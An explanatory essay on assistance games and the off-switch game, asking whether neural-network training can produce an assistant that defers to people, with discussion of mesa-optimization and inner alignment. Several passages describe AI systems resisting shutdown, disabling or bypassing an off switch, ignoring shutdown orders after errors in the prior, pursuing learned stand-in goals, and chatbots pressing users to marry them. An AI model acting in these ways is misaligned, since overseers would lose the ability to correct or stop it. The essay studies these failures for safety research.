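# Whether trained neural networks can embody assistance-game objectives

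## Assistance games, the off-switch result and what both take as given

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working together toward the person's goal, which only the person knows at the start. Both receive the same reward, which depends on that goal. The machine can therefore do well only by working out the goal from what the person does or says, and by holding back when a wrong guess would greatly reduce the reward.

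AI safety researchers took up the model because capable machines are usually built by writing down an objective for the machine to maximize, and people leave things out of objectives. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example about a vacuum robot whose designers reward it for cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again.

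The assistance-game model appeared earlier under two other names. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) called it a hidden-goal Markov decision process, intended for tasks such as guessing which folder a computer user is heading for and offering a shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called their version cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. One of them, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, later built a general programme for AI on it. Quanta Magazine reported that Russell wants machines to have the sole objective of satisfying human preferences, to start out uncertain what those preferences are, and to treat human behaviour as the ultimate evidence about them.

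All of this leaves open how the machine is built. Today's most capable systems are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written code. Whether training can produce a network that plays an assistance game as intended depends a good deal on the details of the game.

### The game

The definition has hardly changed since 2016. In the recent version of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a game consists of:

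- a set of states *s* that the world can be in;
- two sets of actions, one for the person and one for the machine;
- a rule giving the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions;
- a set of possible goals θ, and a reward R(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ) that depends on the state, the person's action, the machine's action and the goal;
- a prior, which gives the probability of each starting state and goal, and which both players know;
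- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The game starts with a state and a goal drawn at random from the prior. The person sees the goal, but the machine does not. At each step, both act and receive the same reward, and the world moves to a new state. The best pair of strategies has the highest expected total discounted reward.

The goal in an assistance game can be very detailed. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game in a version of the video game Minecraft, where θ is a complete three-dimensional plan of the house the person wants, one of about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. The reward for each step is how many block placements or removals closer it brings the building to the plan.

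To learn anything by watching, the machine also needs a human model, a rule π(*a* | *s*, θ) giving the probability that a person with goal θ takes action *a* in state *s*. Fern and colleagues made this rule part of the definition of the game. Their initial guess is that the person is nearly rational and takes an action with probability proportional to exp(*K* · Q), where Q measures how well the action serves the goal and a large *K* means that the person almost always picks the best one. In CIRL the person is a player who chooses a strategy, but the machine still needs a model of that strategy to interpret anything the person does.

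### One round of play

After each action by the person, the machine revises its belief by Bayes' rule. The new probability of a goal is its old probability times π(*a* | *s*, θ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. This raises the probability of goals that made the observed action likely. The machine then calculates the expected reward of each of its own actions under the new belief and chooses the one with the highest.

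Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. The person first makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The machine then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. The goal θ is a number between 0 and 1. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The prior over θ is uniform. Suppose people with θ below one third make two staples, people with θ above two thirds make two paperclips, and everyone in between makes one of each.

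Suppose the person makes two staples. The machine then assigns zero probability to every goal above 1/3, and its belief is uniform from 0 to 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. Under that belief, the expected reward is 90 × 5/6 = 75 for 90 staples, 50 for fifty of each, and 15 for 90 paperclips, so the machine makes staples. Without watching the person, its best expected reward would have been 50. Watching first raises the expected reward to about 67, averaged over everything the person might have done.

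The person also has a reason to make it easier for the machine to learn by watching. When θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each item is worth 1.00, so a person working alone would make two staples. But the machine would respond to two staples by making 90 more, worth 45.9, and to one of each by making 50 of each, worth 50. By giving up 0.02, the person gains 4.1 from the machine's output. This incentive to teach is the main difference between the two founding papers. It is absent in Fern and colleagues' model, which treats the person as part of the environment, with fixed habits.

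The computation is harder than small examples like this one suggest. An ideal machine would also weigh what each of its actions might reveal later. Fern and colleagues proved that this kind of planning is PSPACE-complete even when the world contains no chance, and nobody knows a fast general method for problems in that class. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the machine can forget the history of play and keep only the current state and its belief about θ, which simplifies the problem somewhat, although the belief may still range over 10⁴⁰⁰ houses.

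### The off-switch result

Russell explains why a machine might resist shutdown with the line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A machine that maximizes almost any fixed objective has a reason to keep itself running, even if nobody programmed it to fear death, because it will not achieve the objective if it is switched off.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines what happens to this reason when the machine is unsure of the objective. It reduces the situation to one decision. The machine is considering an action whose value to the person is U. The person knows U, but the machine has only a belief about it. The machine can act at once, bypassing the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by announcing the action and waiting for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off.

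Acting at once is worth E[U], the average of U under the machine's belief. If the machine defers, a rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so the outcome is whichever is larger of U and 0, and deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Now, max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0, whatever U turns out to be. Averages keep that order, so

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

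This proves that deferring is never the worse choice, and that it is strictly better whenever the machine gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative. "The Off-Switch Game" points out that this is the familiar value-of-information theorem, which says that free information never hurts a decision maker. Here the information is the person's choice, which reveals the sign of U.

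Suppose the machine assigns a probability of 0.8 to the action being worth +10 and 0.2 to it being worth −20. Acting has a positive expected value, 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, but deferring has a higher one, 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because the person stops the bad action.

Real people make mistakes. If the person decides wrongly with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, they allow a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*. Deferring then yields 8(1 − *e*) − 4*e* = 8 − 12*e*, which beats the 4 from acting without deferring as long as *e* is below one third. A machine that is certain the action is worth +10 expects 10 from acting and 10(1 − *e*) from deferring, so it gains nothing by deferring even if the person is perfect, and it loses whenever *e* is above zero.

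| Person's error rate *e* | Deferring, for the uncertain machine (acting yields 4) | Deferring, for the certain machine (acting yields 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 6.7 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 5 |

In the bottom row, the person's choice is effectively random, so the off switch is worth no more to the machine than one triggered by chance. The machine has a reason to wait only when the person's choice is linked to the true value of U.

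A fixed error rate is cruder than what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use. Their imperfect person errs mostly when little is at stake, and allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 10 the person in the example blocks the good action about 27% of the time and lets the bad one through about 12% of the time, and deferring is worth about 5.4, still more than 4. For a bell-shaped belief with mean μ and variance σ², they find that the advantage of deferring is

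σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C),

where π′ is the rate at which the person's probability of allowing the action rises with U, and C is the event that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The first term grows with the machine's uncertainty, and the second with the strength of its opinion. Their example of a case where the second term should win is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool on its own. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler a big red off switch.

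So deferring to people has drawbacks when they are fallible, as other work confirms. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, showed that when the person is not perfectly rational, a robot that infers the person's preferences and acts on them can always do better than one that follows literal orders. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, with a person of limited rationality, the machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. But designers can't simply add uncertainty to make the machine safer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the game is worth most to the person when the machine is exactly as uncertain as the evidence warrants. A machine that is more uncertain than that defers more readily but achieves less.

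### What the result takes as given

The proof is short because it assumes a lot. To follow this reasoning and serve the person by doing so, a machine needs the following.

1. A set of possible goals that contains the true one. Fern and colleagues assume that a designer supplies the set, and admit that they do not see how to learn it from observation, since nobody can observe a goal in the way one observes an action. If the true goal is missing, Bayes' rule can only share out the probability among wrong ones.
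2. A prior over those goals.
3. A correct human model.
4. Exact updating of the belief by Bayes' rule.
5. A machine that really does choose the action with the highest expected reward under its belief.

Errors in the human model can be easy to miss, since they can mislead a robot even when it updates its beliefs exactly and the person makes no mistake. In an example from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, a person and a robot stack blocks to build one of two shapes. At one point the first shape needs a block at the side, while for the second a block at the side and a block on top are equally good. The person wants the first shape, to which the robot gives a probability of 0.3, and puts a block at the side. If the robot assumes that people act as though they were alone, that move has probability 1 under the first shape and 1/2 under the second. The robot's belief in the first shape therefore rises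 only to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.35), or about 0.46, and it goes on to build the second. A block on top would have shown that the person wanted the second shape, so the person has no move that gets the first one built. A robot that expected the person to be sending a signal would have read the block at the side correctly.

The first four items together amount to a correct posterior. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) objected that the off-switch theorems depend on this, because an error in the prior or the reward function can cause a machine to ignore a shutdown order and do harm as a result.

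Some further assumptions concern the situation rather than the machine. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, name several: the two players have the same payoffs, asking doesn't reduce the payoff, both know the rules of the game, and the person knows everything the machine knows. They dropped the last assumption and found that the result can fail even with a perfectly rational person. In their example, a person wants to delete some files on a computer that is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system. Only the person knows the version, and only the machine can see whether the deletion code it has obtained suits the old version or the new. Old code is worth +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, where it fails harmlessly. New code is worth +5 on version 2.0 and −5 on version 1.0, which it crashes. If the machine always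 asks, the pair can average at most 1. The best strategy averages 1.75 by having the machine run old code without asking and ask only about new code, so it bypasses the person half the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model is limited because it treats the person's decision as the only source of information about U. If the machine had another source, it might do better to disable the switch, learn more about U, and then decide for itself.

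### How training works

None of the five items on the list is in a neural network when training begins. A network is a long calculation that turns an input, such as a text or the state of a game, into an output. The calculation depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out more or less random. Training requires a loss, a formula that scores how bad an output is. Gradient descent works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats with the next batch of examples. Language models spend the first stage of training learning to predict the next piece of a text this way.

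Reinforcement learning can train a network in the common case where people can judge a result but can't supply the right output. The network acts, a reward function scores the outcome, and an update makes well-rewarded actions more probable. To train a network on an assistance game this way, the training program would sample a goal, hide it from the network, simulate a person who has that goal, and score the network by the shared reward.

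Chatbots learn how to behave largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human judgements about which of several answers is better, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective", and notes that RLHF is now one of several training stages, alongside training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. In RLHF, people only supply judgements, whereas in an assistance game the person is a player whose goal is hidden from the assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues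 think this difference matters because raters can be misled by an answer that only looks helpful, and because a model rewarded for one answer at a time has little reason to ask what the user meant.

These methods all score outputs. Two networks that give the same outputs throughout training get the same scores, whatever goes on inside them, and no step writes a goal, a prior or a model of the human into the weights. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude adds 36 and 59, one path through the network estimates the rough size of the answer while another works out the last digit. When a user asks how it got the answer, Claude describes carrying the one. Training had favoured correct sums without specifying how to compute them. A network that scores well in an assistance game might likewise contain something that works as a belief about the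 user's goal, or it might have learned habits that happened to earn the same reward. This uncertainty is the root of the inner-alignment objection.

Experts have disagreed about how much of a barrier this is. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told Quanta Magazine that deep learning can achieve what Russell wants, given more research. In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Hadfield-Menell described assistance games as primarily a tool for analysis and doubted that the Bayesian inference methods of the time could track the uncertainty that a dangerous system would need.

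How much has to be learned in training depends on the design. In an end-to-end design, a single network learns by playing the game, and all five items on the list, or functional equivalents, have to arise in its weights. In a modular design, a programmer writes the updating or the planning as ordinary code and uses learned networks to estimate some of the numbers it needs, such as the probability that a person with a given goal would take the action just observed. People can read that code, but the networks' estimates still depend on training.

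## The objection that training does not install the objective, and the replies

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who did his doctorate at the Berkeley research centre Russell founded, thinks highly of assistance games as a framework. But in the early 2020s he said he avoided them mainly because he expected advanced AI to come from scaled-up deep learning, and he did not see how assistance games could make that kind of AI safe.

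1. Deep learning is a search over programs. Each setting of a network's weights is a different program, and training looks for one with a low loss.
2. If the result is intelligent, the intelligent thing is the program that the search found, and not the search.
3. To get the safety that assistance games promise, this learned program has to reason like the machine in the game. It has to be uncertain about what people want and reduce that uncertainty by watching them.
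4. Training constrains only how the program behaves on the training inputs.
5. Many programs behave the same way on those inputs. Some of them keep track of what people might want, and others don't.
6. So a good training result does not tell developers which kind of program they have. They can't design the right kind directly either, because the program is learned rather than written.

The office-supplies game is a simple example of this. Suppose developers train a network until it responds perfectly to each of the person's three possible moves, for example by making 90 paperclips after the person makes two. The network could do this by holding a belief about θ, updating it and calculating expected rewards, or by using a table with three rows, one for each move. Both programs earn the same reward in every round, so no amount of further training on this game would distinguish between them.

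Now suppose the person's staple press breaks, and they make two paperclips because they can't make anything else. A program with a belief about θ, and a human model that allows for broken presses, learns nothing from the paperclips, so its belief stays uniform. It makes 50 paperclips and 50 staples, which are worth 50 whatever the person wants. The table still returns 90 paperclips, which are worth only 9 to a person with θ = 0.1.

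The off-switch result doesn't apply to the table either, because the table never compares the value of waiting with the value of acting. A network of this kind might have waited for permission throughout training, but only as a learned response, and the theorem gives no reason to expect it to wait in a new situation.

Shah shows that the wrong kind of program can still get excellent training scores. The likelihood of training producing such a program is a separate question, which depends on which programs gradient descent tends to find.

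### Mesa-optimization and inner alignment

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) supplied much of the vocabulary for this problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it is not an optimizer, because a person did the searching for a design that would work. Gradient descent is an optimizer, since it searches through possible weights. The network it finds may sometimes be one too, for example if it plans by comparing the outcomes of different actions. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below".

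That makes two objectives. The base objective is the one training uses to select a network, such as the total reward. The mesa-objective is the one the network uses to select its actions. With *w* for the weights and π for a policy (a rule for choosing actions), the relation between them is

*w*\* = arg max over *w* of E[O_base(π_*w*)], where π_*w* = arg max over π of E[O_mesa(π | *w*)].

The first expression picks the weights whose policy does best on the base objective. The mesa-objective affects this choice only through the policy it produces, so any two mesa-objectives that produce the same policy in training score equally well on the base objective.

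Inner alignment, in this strict sense, means getting the mesa-objective to match the base objective, and outer alignment means getting the base objective to match what the programmers intended. If developers train a network on an assistance game, the base objective is the shared reward, averaged over the goals that the training program samples. Outer alignment depends on whether the simulated people and their goals are enough like real ones. Inner alignment depends on whether the network pursues that reward or something else that correlated with it during training.

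The strict definition does not apply to the three-row table, which has no objective inside it. The 2023 survey *Large Language Model Alignment* also gives a looser definition, in which inner alignment is whether a system robustly pursues the objective it was given. The looser definition suits assistants better, because an assistant with only a collection of habits can fail a user as badly as one with a wrong goal.

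Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that learns to find the door in a maze. All the doors in training are red. The agent is then put in a maze with a blue door and some red objects that aren't doors. It may go to the door or, just as skilfully, to the red objects, since both goals earned full reward in training. More varied training would remove this ambiguity, but another of their examples is harder to fix. Pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. The delay shows that the reward comes from the light and not from the button, but an agent whose objective is button presses and one whose objective is light will both press the button as often as they can. The data identify the right objective, but training selects on behaviour, which is the same for both agents.

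Hubinger and colleagues treat mesa-optimization mainly as a hazard, and point out that developers might not need to solve inner alignment if they could prevent mesa-optimizers from arising. Developers using the end-to-end design could not take this approach. The machine in the theory calculates the expected reward of its possible actions and chooses the best, so a network that carried out the theory would be a mesa-optimizer, and developers would need training to produce one with the right mesa-objective.

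There is some reason to expect that it would produce one. In a simple model from the same paper, the world contains N kinds of situation, each requiring its own policy, and training has P bits of optimization to spend. It costs *f*(*x*) bits to build a network that does *x* bits of searching for itself in each situation. The remainder goes into ready-made habits, spread over all N situations, so that each situation gets

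(P − *f*(*x*))/N + *x*.

Suppose P is 1,000 bits and a network that does 10 bits of searching takes 500 of them to build. With 10 situations, habits alone provide 100 bits for each and the searching network provides 60. With 1,000 situations, habits provide 1 bit for each and the searching network provides 10.5. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and it leaves out a great deal, but an assistant that has to cope with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses clearly faces highly varied situations. They also suspect that tasks involving people make mesa-optimizers more likely, because a network that can reason about how people pursue goals may be able to use the same machinery for its own choices.

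It is more doubtful whether the mesa-objective would be the right one. Hubinger and colleagues expect that stand-in goals will often take less computation. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but a child avoids stubbing its toe because it hurts, without working out how a sore toe would affect its chances of reproducing. A cleaning robot might likewise do well in training by aiming to sweep dusty floors as often as possible. If it later had the chance to scatter the dust after sweeping, it would do so in order to sweep again. The textbook vacuum robot that dumps out its dirt behaves in much the same way because its designers wrote a bad reward, whereas this robot learned a different goal even though its reward was fine. Experimenters have since trained agents that competently pursue stand-in goals, a failure called goal misgeneralization.

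One of Hubinger and colleagues' considerations favours assistance games, although they don't apply it to such games. They argue that a network is especially unlikely to represent the base objective faithfully when its inputs contain little information about it. Early humans, for example, could observe food and pain but not their genes. In an assistance game, the network can observe the person and must model them anyway to earn much reward. Adopting "what this person wants" as its objective might then take little extra machinery, but other objectives would be about as easy to adopt, such as doing whatever the person would have done next. A network with that objective could earn much of the same reward in training, and would later reproduce the person's mistakes.

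### The update rule and the "red herring"

Richard Ngo, who designed an introductory course on AI safety, objects to Russell's programme for a reason that would apply even if programmers wrote all of the machine's code by hand. A machine that starts out uncertain about what people want needs a rule for revising its beliefs as it observes them. Ngo thinks that specifying a rule that converges on a desirable goal is the same problem as specifying a desirable goal, and he calls the uncertainty "a red herring".

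For example, suppose someone eats crisps every evening. They may want crisps and act accordingly, or they may want to give up crisps but have very little self-control. If both hypotheses give the same probability to everything the person does, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each by the same number every evening. So if the designer's prior makes the first hypothesis four times as probable as the second, it will still be four times as probable after a thousand evenings. Asking the person doesn't solve this, because their answer is also behaviour, and the machine needs a human model to interpret it. The designer's assumptions about how wants lead to actions therefore determine what the machine will conclude.

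Ngo's objection is easy to confuse with Shah's because both end with a machine pursuing the wrong goal. Shah's objection is that developers could choose an excellent update rule and still train a network that doesn't follow it. Ngo's is that the rule itself could be wrong, so a machine that followed it perfectly could arrive at the wrong goal.

Ngo and Shah argued about this online. Ngo had remarked that assistance games were nowhere near as promising as Russell made them out to be. Shah wanted Ngo to describe this as a disagreement about whether neural networks would lead to human-level AI, since he thought everything else followed from that. Another participant thought the problem went deeper and that 99% of it lay in the update rule. Shah found this compatible with his own view. He compared assistance games to the rocket equation, which someone who wants to go to the Moon would have reason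 to be excited about discovering, even though 99% of the work remains.

Ngo was not persuaded. He estimated that CIRL accounts for less than 5% of the conceptual work of solving alignment, and probably less than 1%, whereas the rocket equation accounts for significantly more than 5% of the conceptual work of getting to the Moon. He also denied that his main disagreement with Russell was about neural networks. He cited the criticism that a machine has no further reason to defer to people once it has learned all it can from them, which applies however the machine is built. Shah agreed, and took back his diagnosis if that was Ngo's main disagreement. He thought the criticism had about a 50% chance of being fatal to the approach, but said that if there were no other objections, the approach would obviously be worth pursuing at those odds.

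Neither of them explained how he arrived at his percentages, which are best read as a rough indication of how strongly each felt. The percentages are less useful than the point on which they agreed, that Ngo's objection doesn't depend on deep learning and so would remain even if someone solved inner alignment.

How much the reframing helps seems to depend on what the machine has to learn. It helps a lot in Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game. No programmer could write down in advance the house that each user will want, but the researchers could write down how a house plan determines the reward and build a usable model of how people build. Nobody has anything like this for human values in general. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, has described a conversation in which Russell answered that cognitive science might keep pace with AI, so that the best available model of people would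 always be good enough for the machines of the time. Christiano found this mostly plausible as a brief stopgap, or if AI did much of the cognitive science.

### What the replies answer

A commenter in an online discussion of Ngo's scepticism argued that any sufficiently capable machine will come to reason in roughly Bayesian fashion, whether it was produced by gradient descent or some other method, because a rational machine has to model its own uncertainty and revise its beliefs sensibly. If this argument worked, it would also weaken Shah's.

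This is plausible for beliefs about facts, including facts about what people want. But in the theory, the belief about θ matters because the machine's reward depends on θ. A network that aims for high ratings from users also benefits from an accurate and suitably cautious belief about what they want, but it would use that belief to get ratings. So the commenter's case for safety starts from a machine whose primary goal is already to work out what people want and act on it. An assistance-game player is uncertain about θ but always aims to serve it, whatever it turns out to be, and competence alone doesn't supply that aim.

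Shah himself limits his objection to scaled-up deep learning. He would be excited about assistance games if advanced AI seemed likely to come from explicit planning or search. In such a program, the planner's goal is in a known place, where a programmer can put a belief about the user. Such programs exist. Hubinger and colleagues mention that the best chess and Go systems at the time combined a hand-written tree search with learned judgements about which moves look good. But these games have exact rules and an undisputed winner, and the general-purpose assistants that most people now use are not built this way.

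Russell would like AI in general to move in that direction. *AI* (Russell, 2024), a talk to safety researchers, compares the usual approach to safety with waiting for an alien spaceship to land and then trying to make its contents safe for humanity. He would rather have systems that are safe by construction. He proposes "well-founded AI", built from elements that people understand, combined in ways that people understand. Its tools include probabilistic programming, in which a programmer writes a model of how the data arise and general-purpose software does the inference. The slides for *Safe AI* (Russell, 2023) show deep learning as a single step from sensory input to behaviour, tuned by gradient descent. They show a knowledge-based system as having separate parts for perception, knowledge, an estimate of the current state and deliberation over possible futures. A system of the second type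 could also have a separate part for its belief about the user's goal.

Russell shares a version of Shah's worry about deep learning. He argues that language models learn to imitate people, and because people pursue goals, a good imitation is likely to contain goals too. His example in the 2024 talk is chatbots that tried to persuade users to marry them, which he considers a normal goal for a human but a deviant one for a machine. He accepts that training can produce goals that nobody chose, and concludes that developers should build AI differently.

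The weakness of this reply is that developers may not adopt the approach it recommends. Russell suggested that large language models might turn out to be a detour on the way to human-level AI, but more than two years later, the most capable systems are still trained networks. He also said that assistance-game solvers were not ready to replace ChatGPT or Gemini. He cited a solver that helps people build things in Minecraft as a sign of progress, evidently an early form of the work that Laidlaw and colleagues published the next year. They trained that assistant by reinforcement learning, so Shah's objection applies to it too.

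Hadfield-Menell avoids the objection by making a weaker claim for assistance games. He calls them a tool of analysis, and he told Filan that designing current AI technology as the solution to an assistance game would not meaningfully reduce existential risk on its own. He thinks the theory can identify which research is worth funding, above all research on estimating uncertainty about what people want. His position is sound, but it leaves open whether anyone can build the machine that the theory describes.

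He made another point in that interview that bears more directly on Shah's argument. Academic researchers collect data, stop training and run a test, whereas companies keep adjusting their systems as new data come in and their own goals change. Assistance games build this continuing oversight into the mathematics. If a network in use turns out to have a stand-in goal, its developers can train it further. This helps with visible, reversible mistakes, but only if the network doesn't interfere with the correction. The off-switch result was supposed to guarantee that it wouldn't, so developers can't assume this when asking whether the result applies.

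Laidlaw and colleagues defend assistance games as an alternative to RLHF for training assistants. They report that assistants trained on their game did much better than assistants trained in other ways, with both simulated and real people. These results are evidence that the game is a good base objective, but Shah's argument is about whether a network trained on a base objective ends up pursuing it.

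A better base objective is still worth having. If inner alignment succeeded completely, a network trained by RLHF would pursue high scores from a model of what raters prefer, while a network trained on an assistance game would pursue what the user wants, or at least what the simulated user wants, which is better. But good performance can't show whether training has produced a network with that goal. For example, Laidlaw and colleagues saw helpful behaviours emerge, including adapting when people corrected the assistant. A belief about the house would produce this behaviour, but so might a habit of undoing whatever the person undoes.

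### Two designs and three checks

In the end-to-end design, Shah's argument applies in full, since developers learn from the reward only how well the network as a whole performed.

The modular design reduces the problem. If hand-written code does both the updating and the choosing, the design itself supplies two of the five items that the off-switch result requires. Hubinger and colleagues describe a related advantage of training a network only to predict reward and leaving the choosing to a hand-written optimizer. Training then penalizes a wrong prediction even where it would have led to a good action, whereas in an end-to-end network an error that happens to help goes uncorrected. They add that a learned model of the objective is still underdetermined in situations unlike the training data, so the design doesn't guarantee alignment.

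Correct inference code can still lead to a bad outcome if the estimates it uses are wrong. Suppose that a programmer writes such code for the office-supplies game, and a network estimates how likely a person with each goal is to take each action. If the training data included no broken staple presses, the network may estimate that only people with θ above two thirds make two paperclips. The code then rules out every lower value and calculates an expected reward of 75 for 90 paperclips, so the system makes them. For the person with θ = 0.1, the outcome is as bad as it was with the three-row table. The table would not have revealed the cause of the error, but here a developer can inspect the belief, see that it excludes the true goal, and trace the error to one estimate.

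A learned component can also be a source of goals. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting people well may require something like human judgement inside the network, and Russell's point about imitation applies to a language model used as a model of humans as well as to a chatbot. How much harm such a component could do depends on how much the surrounding code lets it decide.

Developers can make three checks on either design, though they are not equally easy in both.

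| What to check | End-to-end design | Modular design |
|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Test it in situations where the intended goal and likely stand-ins call for different actions | The same, with attention to situations that the learned parts have not met |
| What it represents | Look for a belief about the user's goal in the network's internal activity | Read the belief from the program, and test whether the learned estimates behind it are accurate |
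| Whether the representation drives the action | Change the internal belief and see whether the action changes to match | Confirm that the planner uses the belief, and that no learned part steers the choice around it |

Behaviour alone is weak evidence, because a test can only rule out the stand-in goals that somebody thought of. Finding a belief about the user inside a network is not enough either. A network that pursues high ratings needs such a belief too, and a network might track the user's goal for something else, such as predicting the next message, while habits determine its actions. In the office-supplies game, a developer who had found the network's belief about θ could test its role by altering it to favour staples while the person kept making paperclips. If the network still made 90 paperclips, the belief did not determine its output.

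## Setting the prior: how training goals become the network's assumptions

A network trained on many people with many goals acquires a prior over those goals, even though nobody writes one into it. Under a very common training loss, that prior is the frequency of each goal in training.

A small case shows why. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 training users want A and 100 want B. The network watches each user take one action and outputs a probability for each goal. One particular action has probability 0.5 under A and 0.9 under B, so 450 of the A users take it and 90 of the B users do. The network has the same input all 540 times and has to give the same output, a probability *q* for B. Training scores it by log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the user's true goal. Its total loss on these users is

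−90 log *q* − 450 log(1 − *q*).

This is smallest when *q* = 90/540, or about 17%. Bayes' rule with a 10% prior for B gives the same number, 0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5). Whether the 10% came from a line in the sampling code or from who happened to supply the data, it is now part of how the network interprets that action.

### Why log loss leads to Bayes' rule

The argument works for any number of goals and any amount of behaviour. Let P(θ) be the share of training users with goal θ, and P(*x* | θ) the probability that such a user shows behaviour *x*. The network turns *x* into probabilities *q*(θ | *x*), and its average loss is

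L(*q*) = −Σₓ Σ_θ P(θ) P(*x* | θ) log *q*(θ | *x*).

Since P(θ) P(*x* | θ) equals P(*x*) P(θ | *x*), this can be rearranged as

L(*q*) = Σₓ P(*x*) · [H(*x*) + D(*x*)].

H(*x*) is the entropy of the true posterior P(θ | *x*), the uncertainty that remains for anyone who has seen *x*. The network can't change it. D(*x*) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true posterior and the network's output, which is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when

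*q*(θ | *x*) = P(θ) P(*x* | θ) / Σ_θ′ P(θ′) P(*x* | θ′)

for every *x* that can occur in training. This is Bayes' rule, with the training frequencies as the prior and the training users' habits as the human model.

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, describe a version in which the network is never given the true value of θ and only predicts the next observation in a sequence. The best possible prediction averages the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities, so a network that predicts this well must respond to evidence as if it were updating a belief. They call this process meta-learning. The slow part of inference happens in advance, during training across many tasks, and the trained network then adapts to a new case without any change to its weights.

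Training a network on reward instead of log loss still averages over the sampled goals. The strategy with the highest average reward is the best one for a machine whose prior matches the mix of goals in training. An end-to-end assistant therefore inherits a prior too, although it may have no output that shows developers what that prior is.

These results describe the optimal solution. Ortega and colleagues assume that the network can represent this solution and that training finds it, which they call a very strong assumption. The argument doesn't cover inputs that never occurred in training or sequences longer than any in training. Ortega and colleagues also point out that a network can accidentally learn this kind of adaptation from one long stream of data, and that developers then can't easily control what it learns to infer. The priors of language models are similarly hard to control,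 because the models learn from text that nobody sorted by goal.

### How close trained networks come

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory on 14 small tasks whose exact Bayesian answers can be computed. In ten of them, the network predicts the next observation from a source with a hidden parameter, such as a coin of unknown bias. The other four are two-armed bandits, in which the network repeatedly pulls one of two levers with unknown payoffs to collect as much reward as possible. Each episode lasts 20 steps and has a new hidden parameter. The networks were LSTMs, recurrent networks that read their input one step at a time and carry a memory forward.

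Three of the prediction tasks use coins and differ only in the mix of coins. In one, every bias is equally common, and the exact probability of heads after *h* heads in *n* tosses is (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). In another, most of the coins favour tails, and the probability is (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 6). After three heads in a row, the first formula gives 80% and the second 44%. Networks trained on different mixes therefore had to draw different conclusions from the same tosses, and they learned to do so. Across all 14 tasks, with ten training runs each, the trained networks behaved almost indistinguishably from the exact agents.

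Mikulik and colleagues also tested whether the LSTM's memory plays the same role as the exact agent's state, which for a coin is just two running counts. They fitted a second network to translate the LSTM's memory into the exact agent's state, and found that the exact agent produced the same output from the translated state. Translation in the other direction was less reliable, probably because an LSTM stores more than it needs. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave the exact agent in the same state but may leave the LSTM in different ones.

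In the bandit tasks, even the memory of an untrained LSTM mapped well onto the exact agent's state. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a random recurrent network ends up in a different state after every history, and that a second network can calculate almost anything from that state. Decoding a belief from a network's memory therefore doesn't prove that training put it there.

Such tasks are useful because the right answer is known. Experiments on them show that gradient descent can find the Bayesian solution when the network can represent it. When Mikulik and colleagues used networks with access to only the last few steps, performance dropped sharply. But in these tasks a few numbers summarize everything relevant, and a user's goal is rarely so simple. Nobody can compute the exact posterior over what a real user wants, so a network can't be checked against it. Mikulik and colleagues say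 that in more complex tasks the network may be unable to represent the optimum or training may fail to reach it, and that what the network learns instead needs further study.

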